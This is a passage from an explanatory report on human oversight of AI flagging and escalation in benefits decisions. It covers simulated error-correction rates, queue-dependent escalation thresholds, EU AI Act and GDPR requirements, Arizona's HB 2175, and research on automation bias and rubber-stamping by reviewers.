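| --- | --- | --- |
| 60% | 17 | 24 |
| 80% | 19 | 26 |
| 100% | 21 | 27 |

At 60%, the combined approach reached the target in fewer jurisdictions than risk-based review, which does not use flags and so stayed at 25 jurisdictions. The combined approach did worse because nobody looks at a flagged case again, even if the reviewer failed to correct the error.

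The simulation may be optimistic in other ways. The public records leave out households that auditors found ineligible, so most jurisdictions start the simulation with an error rate below their official one. The simulated reviewers also never change a correct payment to a wrong one, although people in the emissions experiment rejected some correct figures.

The workload depends on the share of flags that are false, which Chohlas-Wood did not vary. When 80% of flags are real, 100 real flags come with 25 false ones, and checking all 125 takes about 10 hours. If only 20% were real, the same 100 would come with 400 false ones, and checking all 500 would take about 42 hours.

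### Why cases without flags need review

Suppose there are 100 errors, each in a different case, and 70 of them leave some trace in the documents. Under the main assumptions, the AI flags 56 of the 70, and reviewers correct about 45 of those. The other 44 errors are in unflagged cases, 14 that the AI missed and 30 that left no trace. An ordinary check that succeeds half the time corrects 22 of these. The table also shows what happens if the AI or the reviewers do worse.

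| AI flags | Reviewers correct | Fixed through flags | Fixed by ordinary review | Left |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 80% | 80% | 45 | 22 | 33 |
| 60% | 80% | 34 | 29 | 37 |
| 80% | 60% | 34 | 22 | 44 |

Errors that the AI misses stay in cases without flags, where ordinary review can still find them, but flagged errors that reviewers fail to correct are not reviewed again. In the simulation, the combined approach had 25 successful jurisdictions when the AI's detection rate was lowered to 60%, and 24 when the reviewers' correction rate was lowered to 60% instead.

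In Massachusetts, checking flags alone left the error rate above 6%, even when reviewers checked every flag, because there were too many errors that the AI could not detect or that reviewers failed to correct. The District of Columbia stayed above the limit even with the combined approach, but met it when reviewers also searched the unflagged parts of flagged cases. That method brought all 27 jurisdictions below the limit, though it usually cost more.

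The estimated benefit of ordinary review also depends on Chohlas-Wood's assumption that a ten-minute check has the same 50% chance of correcting undisclosed income as of correcting a typing error. The auditors who found these errors interviewed households again and collected new information. A reviewer who only rereads the file may do no better than the AI at finding a job that isn't recorded in it.

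### When more is escalated than people can review

An escalation threshold determines how many cases reviewers receive, which may be more than they can handle. Suppose a system escalates 300 of the 1,000 applications it receives each day and staff can review 250. The backlog grows by 50 a day, and after 20 working days 1,000 applicants are waiting, which is four days' work.

The office could instead rush the reviews or lower the threshold. In the worked example near the start, 31 errors remained when reviewers corrected 80% of those in the 300 escalated documents. If rushing lowered that rate to 70%, about 40 errors would remain. If the office lowered the threshold to accept the 50 least doubtful documents unreviewed, and 15% of those were wrong, about 37 would remain. Lowering the threshold is slightly better with these made-up figures, but a real office would need to measure how much accuracy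 its reviewers lose when they hurry.

Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026), in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*, work out how a threshold should respond to a queue. They replace the fixed review cost in Chow's rule with $M(b)$, the cost of adding one more case when $b$ cases are already waiting. This includes the review and the extra delay for later cases. If an error costs $L$, the system should accept an output with probability $q$ of being correct when

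$$q \ge 1 - \frac{M(b)}{L}$$

With the earlier costs of 100 for an error and 2 for a review, the threshold is still 0.98 when there is no delay. If a long queue adds 13 to the cost of escalating a case, the threshold falls to 0.85.

This rule could be hard to defend in a benefits office, because two identical applications might be treated differently depending on how busy the office was. It also assumes that delay does harm comparable to that of an error. An agency that rejects either the unequal treatment or this assumption would need a fixed threshold and enough staff to support it.

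Saketos and colleagues also address the problem that a system gets feedback only on the outputs it escalates. Suppose the model is right 70% of the time at some confidence level, but the first three reviewed outputs are all correct, which has a 34% chance. A system that relies on this perfect record may accept every later output at that level without review, and so never get the feedback needed to correct its estimate.

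The method uses the lowest accuracy that is still plausible given the reviews so far. In a run of 100,000 cases, three correct outputs out of three give an estimate of about 1%, while 100 out of 100 give about 87%. The system therefore escalates more cases at first and fewer as evidence builds up.

The researchers tested this with small Qwen models on mathematics and medical questions, measuring confidence by how often a model's 20 answers to the same question agreed. When all 20 answers to a medical question agreed, the two models in the main tests were right only 79% and 68% of the time. A system that treated agreement as accuracy had 20 to 65 times as much avoidable cost as the best version of the new method. But the experts in these tests were simulated, always gave the right answer, and took no longer over difficult questions. Real reviewers would make mistakes, and the system would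 learn from their wrong answers.

### What the law requires

The EU's AI Act imposes extra duties on "high-risk" systems. Statewatch's *Annex I* reproduces the Act's entry on benefits, which covers systems that public authorities use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim it. The European Commission says this entry excludes, for example, systems that only recommend which official should assess an application. A tool that only sends applications to the right official would therefore avoid these duties, but one that compares an applicant's income with the eligibility rules probably would not.

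The European Commission's consolidated text of *Article 14* requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, stop the system, and "remain aware" of automation bias. Article 14 sets no minimum time per case and no minimum share of errors that reviewers must catch. It requires two people to confirm a result only for certain biometric identification systems.

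The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for the category that includes benefits. Systems already in use by then are generally exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts significant decisions "based solely on automated processing". Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, quotes European regulators' guidance that human involvement must be more than "a token gesture", and the UK regulator's guidance that rubber-stamping a decision does not exempt it from the rule. This matters for escalation because an application that passes every automatic check might get a decision without anyone reading it. Some agencies might avoid this by having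 a person approve every decision, but a quick click would not satisfy the guidance.

The Arizona Legislature's *House Bill 2175* (2025) applies only to refusals. Since the end of June 2026, a health insurer's medical director has had to individually review each claim or prior authorisation request before the insurer refuses it on grounds of medical necessity. The director must use independent medical judgement and may not rely solely on recommendations from any other source.

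The Arizona law does not mention AI, though an earlier version of the bill would have banned using AI to deny such claims. The Arizona Medical Association's *Keeping Healthcare Human* (2026) describes the final law as a ban on AI as the final decision-maker, which fairly summarizes its effect on denials. But an insurer can still use AI to recommend denials, and the law does not limit how many the director reviews. A director who reviewed 200 proposed denials in an eight-hour day would have an average of 2.4 minutes for each.

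### Approval without scrutiny

Green surveyed 41 policies that call for human oversight of government algorithms and argues that they have two flaws. First, people cannot reliably do what the policies expect. They follow wrong advice and override good advice, and automation bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check. Second, a human reviewer makes a poor system look safe and takes the blame when it fails. Austria's employment service, for example, praised the precision of an algorithm that informed decisions about help for job seekers, but called it only a "second opinion" when people criticised it.

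Marques and colleagues' other project shows how hard it can be to tell whether reviewers have checked a model's output or just approved it. GPT-4o summarised companies' funding applications, which ran to more than 50 pages. On a scale where 1 means identical text, the overlap in wording between the reviewers' summaries and the model's scored below 0.35 when reviewers worked without the tool and above 0.9 when they used it. The researchers see this as a gain in consistency, but it may mean that reviewers changed very little. The second test covered only 11 applications and did not measure whether the summaries were correct.

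Some regulators' guidance treats constant agreement with a machine as a sign of rubber-stamping. Green objects that encouraging people to override a machine does not make their overrides correct. Agreement is also a poor measure of scrutiny when a system is accurate. If 98% of outputs are correct, a perfect reviewer agrees with 98% of them, and a careless one might agree with all.

Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, argues that time pressure and productivity targets encourage officials to accept a machine's output. In Spatola's research, people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at noticing even obvious errors. *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that the law focuses on the companies providing AI systems and does not adequately address design and context as causes of automation bias.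 It also argues that the duty to enable awareness of this bias is difficult to enforce.

One reply is that much of Green's evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will be arrested again, which a reviewer cannot look up. A wage on a payslip is easier to check. This reply is weaker for the parts of an application that depend on rules, since people in the emissions experiment caught most wrong digits but missed most errors that required knowledge of the reporting rules. Eligibility decisions involve both figures and rules.

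Green calls it an open empirical question whether oversight can be improved, and mentions promising methods, such as asking reviewers for their own answer before showing them the machine's. A study Green cites found that child welfare staff in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, overrode many of an algorithm's errors. But Green doubts that training and design can fully solve the problem, and argues that even perfect reviewers could not justify a system whose purpose is unjust.

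In the SNAP proposal, a caseworker makes the first decision and the AI looks for mistakes in it, which reverses the usual roles. If a reviewer wrongly dismisses a flag, the caseworker's decision stands, as it would have without the AI. The greater risk may be that staff treat the absence of a flag as proof that a case is correct.

Green would require an agency to justify in writing its use of an algorithm, with evidence that the planned human oversight works, and to get public approval before using it. Green does not propose removing human reviewers. Spatola similarly recommends testing whether officials can still detect failures after long use of a system. For SNAP, the evidence would have to include the share of real flagged errors that reviewers correct under their normal workload. Chohlas-Wood had to assume this share.
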